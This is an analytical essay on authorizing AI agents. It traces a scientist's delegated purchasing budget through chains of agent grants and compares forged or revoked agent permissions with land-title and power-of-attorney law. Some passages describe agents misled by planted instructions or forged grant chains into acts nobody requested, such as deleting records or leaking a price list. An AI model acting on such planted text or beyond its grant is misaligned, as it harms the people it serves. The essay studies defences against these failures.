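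Surapani and colleagues list several questions that organisations would have to settle first: whose word to accept about an agent's role, how quickly to tell each other about withdrawals, and who is liable when something goes wrong. The organisations would also have to translate their permissions. Ana's employer might allow "laboratory supplies", for example, while the bank has no such payment category.

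NIST is planning a project on agent identity and authorization. Booth and colleagues say it will focus at first on agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over the agents and the systems they use, and may cover external agents from untrusted sources later. Ana's payment agent works inside her employer's systems, but to the bank it is an external agent.

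## Checking that the first grant came from an entitled human

A flawless delegation chain proves only that the payment agent's authority came from the root grant. If a stranger had used Ana's account to make that grant, or Ana had left her job the day before, every later link could still pass verification. A registry entry also depends on the validity of the grant behind it. Land title has the same problem, since a title search relies on a sound starting document and a land register relies on a sound first registration.

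Before relying on Ana's grant, a careful bank would want to know five things:

1. The person who made the grant was Ana.
2. Ana held the authority she gave.
3. She meant to make this grant.
4. She understood what it allowed.
5. The grant records all of this in a form that a stranger can test.

No single source sets out this list. It combines requirements and warnings from several.

### Ana's identity and her authority

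The usual evidence of identity is a login, and some logins are much stronger evidence than others. Blackburn and colleagues say that a login through a web browser may give high assurance, while one that relies only on a text message ordinarily doesn't. The level of assurance depends on factors such as whether the method resists phishing and how well it protects the user's key.

An agent may also take instructions from someone who hasn't logged in. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that serve one person but come into contact with others. Some long-lived personal agents accepted superficial signs of identity as proof that someone was their owner, and voice assistants could mistake a nearby speaker for the main user. If Ana's planning agent obeyed anyone who typed her name, a stranger could start a chain of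 grants that appeared to come from her.

A protocol built to trace actions to humans may not establish that a human was involved. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, whose signed tokens record a person's authorization and each agent's later step. The person's identifier can be an email address or any label the application chooses, and proof that it belongs to a human is optional. A bank could therefore verify every signature and still have to trust the issuer that the person exists.

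Once the bank knows it is dealing with Ana, it needs evidence that she may spend the money. Bucci and Lu write that a person's authority can come from a role, a contract, a legal instrument, or a relationship such as parent and child. Ana's comes from her role, so the best evidence is a current statement from her employer that she manages the laboratory and may spend up to $10,000. Her login is a poor substitute because it would still work if her employer cut her limit to $3,000, even though her $5,000 grant would then be too large.

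Blackburn and colleagues keep identity and authority separate for this reason. They point out that an expired driving licence weakens the evidence of who someone is but doesn't show that the person has lost their job. They also write that "Approval cannot cure a lack of authority", so asking Ana to confirm the grant again wouldn't help if she had no right to make it.

The law may sometimes protect a bank that gets this wrong. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses apparent authority, a doctrine under which someone can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. Ana's employer might therefore have to honour a purchase above her limit. But it is uncertain how courts will apply the doctrine to AI agents, so the bank would be unwise to rely on it.

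### What Ana meant and what she understood

South and colleagues want users to sign their grants, partly to ensure that they gave permission knowingly. A signature is weak evidence of knowing permission, because software can produce one after a careless click. A record of what Ana saw and did would be better. For individual payments that need human approval, Blackburn and colleagues would show the approver the payee, the amount and any warnings, then tie the approval to the payment's fingerprint.

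With agents, there may be no clear moment of approval to record. South gives the example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a spoken command. Older software would have received a button click or a completed form, but the agent has to work out what permission the user is giving. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found five that predict the user's policy from context instead of asking the user to set it. Even if the predictions are good, a bank looking for Ana's grant would find only a program's guess about what she would have granted.

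Mistakes at this stage can have legal consequences. South and colleagues cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. The Act can release a person from the effects of a mistake made while dealing with an electronic agent if the system offered no reasonable way to correct it. A confirmation screen may therefore protect the supplier as well as Ana.

A user can also approve a grant deliberately without understanding it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

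South and colleagues suggest letting people write permissions in plain language. A language model turns these into precise rules, which the user reviews and corrects. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in one project's folders but not in any financial folders. The model then lists the project's resources and explicitly blocks a folder called "financials2023".

This approach is sensible, but South and colleagues admit that users may miss subtle errors in the translation, especially in long rules. An attacker might also manipulate the model into writing rules that allow too much. They therefore recommend relying mainly on precise limits on resources and using plain-language instructions as additional guidance. Most of Ana's grant is precise enough, since anyone can understand $5,000 and 18:00. "Any seller of laboratory supplies" is vaguer, and she and the bank might disagree about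 whether it includes a furniture shop that sells laboratory stools.

### Putting the evidence in the grant

The bank can't check facts that nobody recorded. Bucci and Lu warn that a credential may show what kind of action an agent can take but not the conditions or purpose of the permission. If Ana wanted gloves for Thursday's experiment but the token records only "pay up to $5,000", the bank can't tell that a centrifuge is outside her request.

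In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed using separate credentials for the user, the agent and the delegation:

| Credential | What it records | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is | Ana has logged in |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, and optionally its abilities and limitations | This is the planning agent |
| Delegation token | What the user allows the agent to do, and until when | The agent may spend $5,000 until 18:00 |

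Ana would first log in to an OpenID provider, a service that confirms users' identities to other websites. She would register the planning agent there, then sign a delegation token containing references to the other two tokens, such as their fingerprints. Nobody could attach her permission to a different agent without detection. Any service that trusts the provider could check all three tokens.

The arrangement avoids shared passwords, but South and colleagues acknowledge that users may have to sign in separately for each service and that the provider can track what their agents do across services.

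I infer a further gap for Ana's bank. The user's token identifies her and the delegation token shows what she delegated, but neither shows that she had authority over the $5,000. This matters less in the paper's example of someone booking a holiday, who is presumably spending their own money.

Later work fills some of the gaps. The OpenID Foundation paper that South led, published that October, recommends access tokens that identify both the user and the agent, and covers chains of agents in more detail. It also notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions. Dalugoda's tokens include a written statement of what the human authorized, and can record joint approval by linking a second person's token to the first. But the protocol doesn't enforce the statement, and in its first version the issuer's key signs every step, so a signature doesn't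 prove which agent acted. Blackburn and colleagues use the employer's current record as evidence of Ana's own authority.

### A proof that every permission starts with a human

*Overlaying Governance*, a June 2026 paper from Huawei, makes the human's entitlement part of every check. The design adds agents to an organisation's existing access rules, which it stores as relationships, such as "Alice may view this folder" and "Alice has delegated to the planner". When an agent asks to use a resource, the software works out two sets of agents:

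allowed agents = D ∩ S

An agent has to be in two sets, D and S. D contains every agent that has received a delegation, directly or through other agents, from a human who is entitled to use the resource in that way. S contains every agent with an active session in a part of the organisation that covers the resource.

The paper proves that whenever the system permits an agent's action, there is at least one human for whom all of these are true:

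- The organisation's original rules allow that human to take the action.
- An unbroken path of delegations leads from the human to the agent, and every condition on the path still holds.
- The agent has an active session in a scope that covers the resource.

The proof relies on the system treating humans and agents as separate types, so an agent can't get permission through the rules for humans and must be in both D and S. Every agent in S has a suitable session. The software builds D by starting with entitled humans and following valid delegations, so every agent in D has a chain of valid delegations from an entitled human. If Ana lost her right to spend, her agents would fail the next check unless another entitled person had also delegated to them.

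The theorem depends on six assumptions, mostly about how the organisation writes its rules. For example, every delegation path must start with a human, the starting rule can't include anyone the original rules exclude, and the rules can't be circular. An organisation could satisfy all six and still have false information in its records.

The software recognizes a human only by an entry marked as human, so a program registered as an employee would count as a valid start of a chain under the theorem. The design also relies on other systems for accurate information about identities and delegations, so it can't detect that Ana left yesterday if nobody has updated her entry. It can stop only requests that pass through its checks, and an agent with a saved password for another route to the bank could bypass them.

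The organisation itself also has to define when one kind of permission is narrower than another, although deadlines narrow automatically because every condition on the path must hold. The paper assumes a single trust domain, meaning one set of systems under common control. Ana's bank is outside that domain and would have to accept her employer's answer.

The checks seem fast enough for ordinary use. In simulations with up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 relationships, the median check took less than seven milliseconds. In the largest test, the average check took 2.2 times as long as it did without agents.

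### Approving too much

Asking a human to approve every action doesn't reliably solve many of these problems, because people stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, 105 of which involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by turning on a "YOLO mode" that allows everything. Without automatic approval, a user could face hundreds of prompts in one session.

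Michael and Roesner found a similar problem when they tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most relied at least partly on frequent approval requests. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Some products also used a language model to review actions automatically, which interrupted users less but gave them little control or explanation.

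A standing grant avoids the interruptions, but it tends to be too broad. Bucci and Lu say this is because writing precise limits is inconvenient, and because some systems request extra access as a precaution and have little incentive to ask for less. If Ana let her agent buy "anything the laboratory needs" for a year, every purchase could trace back to a genuine grant she had long forgotten.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people do better when they set their own rules in advance. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending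 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private information.

The group with rules did worst. Its block rate for unrequested actions was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than that of automatic review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. A human had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

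Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the experiment can't show why people who had written rules approved more. The participants were also supervising a simulation. Still, the 133 approvals are a reason not to treat a recorded "yes" as proof that a person wanted something, since each would look like good evidence of human consent in a delegation chain.

South suggests letting fixed policies handle routine actions and asking the human only about unusual or risky ones. This seems better than asking about everything, though it works only if people read the remaining requests. Ana, for example, might let the agents reorder gloves from Alder without asking but require her approval for any new supplier.

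### Genuine credentials for an act nobody requested

Sometimes the human makes a sensible grant and an agent uses it for something else. The agent may misunderstand its task or follow planted instructions, like those hidden in the inbox of invoices. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that such instructions can change an agent's behaviour after an authorization check has succeeded. All the credentials are genuine and the human granted the permission, but the human never asked for this act.

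*Overlaying Governance* describes a design that limits the damage from planted text, which can't add to an agent's permissions as long as every request goes through the checks. But the design would still allow an unwanted action within the agent's existing permissions.

Records only partly help investigators. Dalugoda's protocol can reveal an action with no delegation behind it, but it can't detect a misled agent that records a genuine step and describes it falsely.

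Catching these cases requires comparing the action with the original request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Ana's grant could include a shopping list as well as a spending limit, and software outside the agents could compare each order with it before the bank received a payment request. This would work well for twelve boxes of gloves, but it would be much harder if she had asked the agents to keep the laboratory stocked, because somebody would have to judge whether each purchase served that purpose.

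Chen and colleagues found no safeguard in their 58 studies that was shown to reliably stop invalid approvals or false evidence from leading to consequential actions. A narrow root grant at least limits how much a misled agent can waste.

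## What to do about a forged link

Narrow limits on Ana's grant won't help if somebody forges one of the later links. Land law has had centuries to work out what should happen after a forgery. The forger has often disappeared, leaving an owner who never signed anything and a buyer who paid in good faith, both claiming the same land.

Suppose Moreno owns a house. A forger signs a deed in Moreno's name and sells the house to Nash, who suspects nothing. Nash later sells it to Ortiz, who suspects nothing either.

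### Forged deeds in an archive

Under deeds recording, Moreno still owns the house. A forged deed transfers no title, so Nash had nothing to sell to Ortiz. American recording laws protect buyers against earlier unrecorded deeds, but not against invalid ones. *Marketable Record Title Act* (Powell, 1970), a comment on a Florida case, explains that someone who claims under a forged deed gets no title, even if they relied on the record without knowing of the forgery. Further sales don't change this, though title insurance may cover Ortiz's loss.

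Moss and Beck (2022), in *What is the issue with land registration?*, argue that for this reason deeds systems protect the true owner best. Title registration helps buyers, but it also makes it easier for an owner to lose land through someone else's fraud or mistake.

### Two rules for registers

Legal systems with title registration have two main ways to handle a forged transfer. Under deferred indefeasibility, Moreno can get the house back from Nash, who dealt with the forger, but if Nash sells it to Ortiz and Ortiz registers, Ortiz keeps it. Under immediate indefeasibility, Nash is safe as soon as he registers. *A Tangled Web Indeed* (Carruthers, 2015) describes this as a choice between static security, which lets owners keep what they have, and dynamic security, which lets property pass safely to new owners.

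The deferred rule comes from *Gibbs v Messer*, a case from the colony of Victoria that Teh (1974) recounts in *Breskvar v. Wall*. Mrs Messer went overseas and left her certificate of title with her solicitor, Cresswell. He forged a transfer to "Hugh Cameron", a man he had invented, and had Cameron registered as the owner. Posing as Cameron's agent, he borrowed a large sum from the McIntyres on a forged mortgage of the land. Mrs Messer discovered the fraud when she came home, but Cresswell had vanished.

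The Victorian courts upheld the McIntyres' mortgage, so Mrs Messer could clear her land only by paying it off. They also ordered the registrar to pay her costs from a state fund. The registrar appealed to the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from the colonies. In 1891 the Privy Council gave Mrs Messer her land back free of the mortgage. Lord Watson reasoned that the McIntyres had dealt with a forger, not a registered owner, and called the result unfortunate. He added that a forged document on the register could still "become the root of a valid title" for a later buyer in good faith.

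Teh finds a gap in this reasoning. Lord Watson didn't explain how the first person to rely on a forgery could get no title and still pass a good one to somebody else.

Courts disagreed about the rule for decades. In *Clements v Ellis* (1934), an estate agent had kept the money meant to pay off a mortgage and forged a document saying the lender had released the mortgage. The High Court of Australia split two to two, which left in place a lower court's decision to restore the mortgage. According to *The Duel between Immediate and Deferred Indefeasibility* (1999), Justice Dixon's opinion was so influential that the deferred rule prevailed in Australia for about thirty years.

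The Privy Council adopted the immediate rule in *Frazer v Walker* (1967). Alan and Flora Frazer owned a farm in a suburb of Auckland. In 1961 Mrs Frazer arranged to borrow £3,000 from Edward and Nellie Radomski, claiming to act for her husband as well. She signed his name on the mortgage before taking it to her solicitors' office, where a clerk witnessed both signatures. The Radomskis registered the mortgage that July. When Mrs Frazer failed to repay them, they sold the farm at auction to Douglas Walker, who registered his purchase in November 1962. Walker sued Mr Frazer for possession, and Mr Frazer replied that his signature was a forgery.

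Everyone agreed that Walker and the Radomskis had acted in good faith. The Privy Council held that the Radomskis' mortgage had become secure when they registered it, and that Walker therefore owned the farm. Mr Frazer was entitled to compensation, as Armstrong (2007) notes in *A Comparative Analysis*, but he couldn't get the farm back.

*Indefeasibility of Title*, a case note in the Sydney Law Review, points out that the court didn't need to decide whether the Radomskis' title was good. Walker bought from people whose mortgage was already registered, so he would have won under the deferred rule too. Australia's High Court nevertheless adopted the immediate rule in 1971. When a judge in Victoria revived the deferred rule in 1991, other judges of the same court soon refused to follow him.

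One of those later cases shows how hard the immediate rule can be on owners. Peter Vassos asked his son Tommy to refinance a $130,000 loan on land they owned with Peter's daughter, Anne. Tommy forged his father's and sister's signatures on a mortgage to a bank and on a $500,000 guarantee. Peter and Anne asked the court to declare the bank's title defective, but they lost because the bank had taken no part in the fraud.

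### Correction and compensation

Some legal systems have since given owners more protection. Queensland, New South Wales and Victoria now require mortgage lenders to take reasonable steps to confirm a borrower's identity. Carruthers explains that in Queensland, a lender that skips these steps loses the protection of the immediate rule if the mortgage is forged. In the other two states, the registrar may cancel the mortgage. The lender also can't claim state compensation for a loss it could have avoided by checking. Reid, a property scholar at the University of Edinburgh, describes two broader reforms. Scotland has adopted the deferred rule, while New Zealand has kept the immediate rule but lets courts return property to the original owner.

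England combines correcting the register with paying compensation, and the results are hard to predict. Carruthers found conflicting decisions under the 2002 statute, but concluded that the original owner would most likely recover the land. In *Swift v Land Registrar* (2015), someone forged a mortgage on Mrs Rani's home. The registry removed the mortgage and argued that the lender had lost nothing, because Mrs Rani could have had it set aside anyway. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Mrs Rani's home stayed free of the mortgage, and the lender could claim compensation from the registry.

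The table shows who would end up with Moreno's house and who could claim from the state, assuming that Nash and Ortiz both paid, registered and acted honestly.

| System | If Nash still has the house | If Ortiz has bought it | State compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeds recording | Moreno gets it | Moreno gets it | Normally none |
| Deferred indefeasibility | Moreno gets it | Ortiz keeps it | Moreno, if Ortiz keeps it |
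| Immediate indefeasibility | Nash keeps it | Ortiz keeps it | Moreno |
| England, on the cases up to 2015 | Probably Moreno | Probably Moreno | Often whoever loses the house |

Nash may lose the house without compensation under the deferred rule. Cooper, in *The Versatility of State Indemnity Provisions*, explains that some Canadian schemes pay only for losses that the registration law itself causes. Nash would have lost the house under the ordinary law of forgery too, so those schemes would pay him nothing.

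Moreno may have to wait for the money under the immediate rule. Carruthers says that in four Australian jurisdictions, an owner like Moreno can claim directly from the state. In the other four, the owner usually has to pursue the wrongdoer first, and can claim from the state if the wrongdoer is dead, bankrupt, missing or unable to pay.

### A forgery old enough to ignore

Even under deeds recording, a forged deed can eventually stop mattering. The Supreme Court of Florida's *Marshall v. Hollywood, Inc.* (1970) concerned a large tract in South Florida. In 1913 Mathew Marshall and Carl Weidling transferred it to a company in which Marshall held two-thirds of the shares. When Marshall died in December 1923, his widow, Louise, knew nothing about the company, and she left the state within a month.

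Frank Terry then forged Mrs Marshall's signature on an application to administer the estate. He wrote false minutes dissolving the company and prepared a deed transferring its land to himself and others. They sold the land in 1924. Most of it later went through a forced sale, and Hollywood, Inc. recorded its deed in February 1931. Mrs Marshall died in 1945 without learning what she had lost. Marshall's brother uncovered the fraud in November 1966 and sued on behalf of the estate.

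He was too late. In 1963 Florida had passed a marketable title act with a thirty-year period. The forged deed predated the starting deeds that the act recognized, and the court held that the act extinguished claims based on earlier events, "whether based upon forgeries or not". The estate lost the land and received no compensation under the act.

The estate's lawyers had warned that such a ruling would show "land pirates" how to steal large areas of wild land. Powell thought this unlikely. Most land changes hands at least once in thirty years, and the act protects owners who live on their land, are listed on the tax roll, or file a notice of their claim. These points are fair, but they don't help an heir who doesn't know she owns the land.

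In some states, a void deed can also serve as the starting deed. Most states with such acts let a wild deed do so, according to Powell, although the Illinois Supreme Court refused in 1968. Minnesota's highest court had also refused in 1957, but the legislature changed the law two years later. Several states limit the danger by requiring the person who relies on the act to possess the land.

### Four kinds of forged link

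An agent's permission can be "forged" in at least four senses, and no single check catches them all. The classification below is inferred from how the designs work.

| Defect | What reveals it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Checking every grant against its grantor's key | Reading the grants without checking the signatures |
| Genuine signature made with a stolen key | A report of the theft, or a grant missing from the grantor's own records | Following the chain alone |
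| Genuine links from different chains | Evidence that ties every link to the same job | Checking each link separately |
| False registry entry | Comparing the entry with the signed grants | Consulting the registry alone |

A forged link is easiest to catch when its signature is invalid. If somebody changes the payment agent's limit from $400 to $4,000, the bank's software can detect the change at once. The clerk who witnessed Mrs Frazer's mortgage had no such test for her husband's signature. A registry can also catch this kind of forgery if it checks signatures before recording grants. Neither the bank nor the registry can run this check if the agents never signed their grants.

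A link forged with a stolen key is much harder to detect. The thief's signature is mathematically valid, even though the key's owner never made the grant. Checking that the sender holds the key doesn't help, because the thief has it. A registry helps only after somebody reports the theft, unless it requires the grantor to confirm each new grant separately.

Even after the theft is reported, somebody has to work out which signatures came from the thief. The dates inside the grants don't settle this, because a thief can backdate them. An independent record of when each grant was received, like a county office's stamp on a deed, would be more useful.

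A bank can catch a false registry entry by also asking for the signed grants, because none of them would support it. Agent registries should not adopt the immediate rule used for land, which makes an entry effective even if there is a forgery behind it. The rules on losses make the reasons clearer.

### Joined chains

To see how the third defect could arise, suppose the planning agent also buys books for Ana's colleague Ben, who has given it $100, and passes that job to the same purchasing agent. A false chain might put Ana's root grant in front of a link from Ben's job. Every signature would be genuine, each recipient would match the next grantor, and the amounts would shrink as they should, but the chain would end in a job Ana never asked for. A title searcher could make a similar mistake if two landowners were both called John Smith.

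In February 2026, a message to the IETF's OAuth working group reported that the token exchange standard doesn't require enough checks to stop a server from certifying a chain of delegation that never happened. In July 2025, Microsoft had patched a critical flaw in Entra ID, its identity service for organisations. The service didn't properly check tokens that identify an acting party, which could allow impersonation across customers' systems.

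The earlier names in a chain are for information only, but companies increasingly rely on them for audits, to spot unusual behaviour, and to confirm that a human was involved. A false history could therefore do harm even if it never led to a payment.

One remedy is for the issuing server to compare the evidence it receives before it creates a new token. The current token would name the agent that may act next, and the server would refuse any other. The standard already has a field for this, but it is optional and identifies only the agent. The purchasing agent is the right agent for both Ana's job and Ben's, so the server also needs evidence of which job the agent is doing.

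The draft by Prasad and colleagues supplies that evidence by giving every token in a job the same identifier. Ana's job and Ben's would have different identifiers, so their links wouldn't match. This simple fix works even when the agents don't sign their own steps, but it can't distinguish two branches of the same job. If Ana's planning agent ordered gloves through one branch and chemicals through another, the tokens in both branches would carry the same identifier.

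The linked fingerprints in the same draft can separate the branches, because a link from the chemicals branch wouldn't fit the history of the gloves branch.

The draft also lets an agent that receives a request sign an acknowledgment accepting responsibility for that step. If the purchasing agent had acknowledged Ben's request but not Ana's, the missing acknowledgment would be a warning. The server adds an agent to the chain only when that agent passes the work on, not when it accepts the request.

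An easier precaution, which isn't in the draft, would be to give each agent a different key for each person it serves. A link signed for Ben then couldn't pass as one signed for Ana. This would mean more keys to manage, and it wouldn't help if a thief stole the right one.

### Responding to a forged grant

Suppose a thief copies the planning agent's key at 11:05 and uses it to sign the $1,200 grant to the purchasing agent. The forged grant also gives access to the laboratory's order files. Ana's employer discovers the theft and tells the bank at 12:40, just as the request for $380 arrives. By then, agents relying on the grant have spent $150 on gloves from Alder, deleted some old order records, and sent a price list to an outside company. The order of response below is inferred from how the systems work and is not an established procedure.

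The bank should first refuse the $380 payment. A mistaken refusal would delay Ana briefly, which is better than a mistaken payment that might lose $380 and take time to recover. The bank should also keep the request and its chain, because investigators will need them.

Next, Ana's employer should suspend everything that depends on the forged grant, including the payment agent's permission, even though the purchasing agent's signature on it is genuine. Ana's root grant can stay in force, but the planning agent's key can't, and any other grant that the key may have signed since 11:05 is suspect. At this stage, suspending these permissions is better than cancelling them because the employer can restore them if the report turns out to be wrong. The employer also has to warn other services that might accept the same tokens, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

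The employer then needs to find out what has already happened. The bank has records of its own payments but not of the deleted records or the price list, so each service must search its own logs. A shared job identifier makes this much easier. The search should start from the time of the theft, not its discovery. An agent might take thousands of actions in 95 minutes, whereas Terry's chain of title in Florida contained only a handful of transfers before the land reached Hollywood, Inc., even though his forgery went undiscovered for more than forty years.

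Undoing the damage should begin with whatever will soon be harder to undo. Alder may be able to cancel the gloves if they haven't left the warehouse. The employer may be able to restore the deleted records from a backup. The employer can't recall the price list. It can ask the outside company to destroy its copy, but it can't be sure that no one made another.

After that, the employer should notify everyone affected, including Ana, Alder, and any business or person whose information got out. Alder needs to know whether the glove order still stands, so a general warning that "an agent was compromised" isn't very useful to it. If Ana wants the gloves anyway, she can make a new grant for them.

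That leaves the question of who pays for whatever nobody could undo.

### Protecting a verifier who acted in good faith

Suppose the bank had paid the $380 at 12:30, before anybody reported the theft, when the chain passed every check and the registry showed no problem. One could reasonably argue that the bank shouldn't have to refund the money, because it had no way to discover the theft, while Ana's employer controlled the key and could have guarded it better. If banks had to bear every loss of this kind, they would probably ask a human to confirm many more payments, which would make agents much less useful. The immediate rule for land rests on a similar concern for people who rely on a register.

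On the other side, Ana's employer never agreed to the payment and may not have been careless, since the thief might have used a flaw in software that the employer couldn't inspect. A bank with complete protection also has little reason to do more than the minimum. Because it sees payments from many customers, it may be better able than one laboratory to notice that something is wrong.

The Australian mortgage rules suggest a sensible compromise that protects verifiers who take reasonable steps. The employer would bear the loss if the bank had checked the whole chain and obtained a recent answer about its status, but the bank would bear it if it had read only the last grant. Cooper argues that compensation rules are useful partly because they influence behavior, and this rule would encourage banks to make the checks. Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult, because a live status check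 may be excessive for a $4 purchase and inadequate for a $400,000 payment.

A rule can protect the bank without treating the forged grant as valid. Land law often can't separate the two, because Moreno and Nash can't both own the house. With agents, the law or a contract could excuse the bank for the 12:30 payment and still end the purchasing agent's permission immediately.

The deferred rule also makes little sense for agents. The payment agent got its $400 permission from the purchasing agent, much as Ortiz got the house from Nash. But Ortiz paid for the house, while the payment agent paid nothing for its permission. If that permission survived the forgery, the thief would benefit most.

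The passage of time isn't a good reason to cure a forged permission either. Thirty years after a deed is forged, people may have built homes on the land, and witnesses may have died. The people relying on Ana's chain have had it for a few hours, and none of them would lose a home if a permission ended, though an order might be delayed.

The most important difference from land title is how well money can repair the harm. If Mr Frazer received the value of his half of the farm, he could buy other land, though Cooper warns that money isn't always a satisfactory substitute for property. The farm also still existed, so the court could choose who should have it. If an agent with a forged permission deletes the only copy of an experiment's results, a court can't restore them. If the agent discloses a patient's medical history, returning the file doesn't make the information private again. Making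 the forged permission valid would also let the agent do the same thing again.

The case for strict checking is therefore strongest before an irreversible action. A bank might reasonably accept a small risk of forgery on a $380 order that Alder can refund. Before deleting research data, a service should get fresh confirmation from someone entitled to give it, even when every signature in the chain is valid.

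## What to do about an expired or revoked link

A verifier may also find a grant that, unlike a forged one, was genuine when made but has since expired or been revoked. The same problem arises in land law when an attorney sells a house under a power of attorney that is no longer in force.

### A sale after the owner's death

Suppose Iris owns a cottage in England and gives her brother Hugh a power of attorney to sell it. She dies abroad on a Monday, which ends the power. On Wednesday Hugh signs a transfer to Kamal, who pays the full price and has not heard that she died.

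Section 5 of the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* protects Kamal if he didn't know the power had ended. The sale is then as valid as if the power still existed. If he knew that Iris had died, the law treats him as knowing that the power had ended. The section also protects Hugh from liability for acting without authority if he didn't know she had died.

The Act also helps the next buyer. If Kamal sells to Lena, she can't easily find out what he knew on that Wednesday. The law conclusively presumes that he didn't know the power had been revoked if he and Hugh completed their sale within 12 months of the power taking effect. If they completed later, Kamal can give Lena the same protection by formally declaring that he didn't know, as long as he does so within three months of her purchase. This is probably why HM Land Registry's rules on evidence of revocation apply only to powers more than 12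 months old.

NCCUSL, a body of lawyers appointed by state governments, drafted the American model, the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), for states to adopt. Under the act, the end of a power doesn't affect anyone who acts under it in good faith without actually knowing that it has ended. According to the official comment, if the principal has died and the other party doesn't know, the deal binds the heirs even if the agent knows. The Utah Legislature has enacted the rule almost word for word.

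The uniform act also penalizes people who refuse a properly acknowledged power of attorney, with some exceptions. In exchange, it doesn't require them to investigate the agent. That is fair when checking whether someone is still alive could take days. Excusing Ana's bank from checking would be a poor rule, because the bank may be able to check her grant in a fraction of a second and shouldn't benefit from choosing not to. Requiring reasonable checks, as suggested for forged grants, seems better here too, though this is an inference from statutes not written for AI agents.

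### Four ways for a grant to end

According to NCCUSL, a power of attorney can end in several ways, for example when the principal dies or revokes it, when it reaches an end date in the document, or when its purpose is completed. An AI agent's grant can end in similar ways, and the bank needs different evidence to detect each one.

| How the grant ends | Example | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
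| Expiry | The payment agent's deadline was 13:00, and it is 13:01 | A clock |
| Revocation | Ana withdraws the planning agent's permission at noon | News of the withdrawal |
| Loss of the underlying right | Ana's employer cuts her limit to $3,000 but leaves her $5,000 grant alone | The employer's current record |
| End of the task | The agents have ordered the gloves, but the token has 40 minutes left | A record of the task and its progress |

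Expiry is the simplest case because the token contains the deadline. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies narrowing to a grant's lifetime, but software should compare deadlines rather than durations. If the planning agent gets an hour's permission at 11:00 and passes on an hour's permission at 11:50, the durations match, but the new grant would outlast the old one by 50 minutes.

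When Ana's limit falls, every signature in her chain stays valid and nobody has revoked anything. The bank could reject her $5,000 grant or treat it as a $3,000 grant. Reducing the grant seems fairer, because Ana did nothing wrong when she made it, and the $380 payment is within either limit. If she had lost her job instead, the whole chain should end.

A finished task is harder to detect. Surapani and colleagues call authority that becomes outdated or excessive as work proceeds "authorization decay." A token may stay valid after its task ends, or it may expire partway through, and somebody must then renew it without a record of why the agent needed it. They also point out that a call may be valid as a task's first step but not as its fiftieth. Asking a human to renew permission more often would bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

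### Agents with several grantors

In a simple chain, revoking one grant ends every grant below it. But suppose Ana's colleague Ben has a stockroom agent that gave the purchasing agent the same permission to buy from Alder. Ana's side may want to stop using the purchasing agent while Ben's side still needs it.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that revoking a grant should remove exactly those agents whose every path back to a root used that grant. In symbols:

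T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

G is the network of grants and e is the revoked grant. Reach(G) is the set of agents that an unbroken path of valid grants connects to a root, and the backslash means "leaving out". T is therefore the set of agents that had authority before the revocation and have none after it. Here are the results for the purchasing agent with one grantor and with two:

| Grantors of the purchasing agent | Revoked | Agents with authority afterwards | Agents to cut off |
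|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | Planning agent's grant | Planning | Purchasing, payment |
| Planning and stockroom agents | Planning agent's grant | Planning, stockroom, purchasing, payment | None |
| Planning and stockroom agents | Both grants | Planning, stockroom | Purchasing, payment |

The last two rows show why software can't assess two simultaneous revocations independently. Suppose the planning agent and the stockroom agent withdraw their grants at the same moment. If the software compares each withdrawal with the original network, it finds both times that the other grant still supports the purchasing agent. Both calculations give an empty list, so the purchasing agent keeps its access despite having no grantor. The software has to either remove both grants before working out who still has access, or remove one, update the network and then remove the other. The second method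 is difficult if two organisations keep separate copies of the network.

Liu, Yu and Jiang tested how often separate calculations go wrong, using 39,991 sets of two to four revocations in randomly generated networks. On average, the separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets in each network. The error wasn't rare in these networks, but the test didn't measure how common it is in real systems.

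Another experiment ran agent workflows in LangGraph, a popular framework for building them. It ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, which produced 500 records of who had delegated to whom. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had several grantors. In 8, agents from different organisations shared an agent.

The runs included 320 revocations in which the agent had another grantor. VERA kept the agent working in all 320, while a rule that revokes the whole branch below a withdrawn grant would have wrongly cut it off every time. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed into another organisation, a rule that looks only at one organisation's records left at least one agent in place that it should have removed.

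The 13 and the 8 aren't good estimates of how common sharing is, because the researchers wrote the workflows, and 18 of the 25 combinations were variations on a single customer-support example. Repeating each combination 20 times tested the software's stability but added no new kinds of workflow. A search of 28 applications written by other people gives some independent support. It produced 47 diagrams of agents and tasks, 31 of which had a point with several parents. But most of the diagrams contained loops, which VERA can't process until somebody separates the repeated steps.

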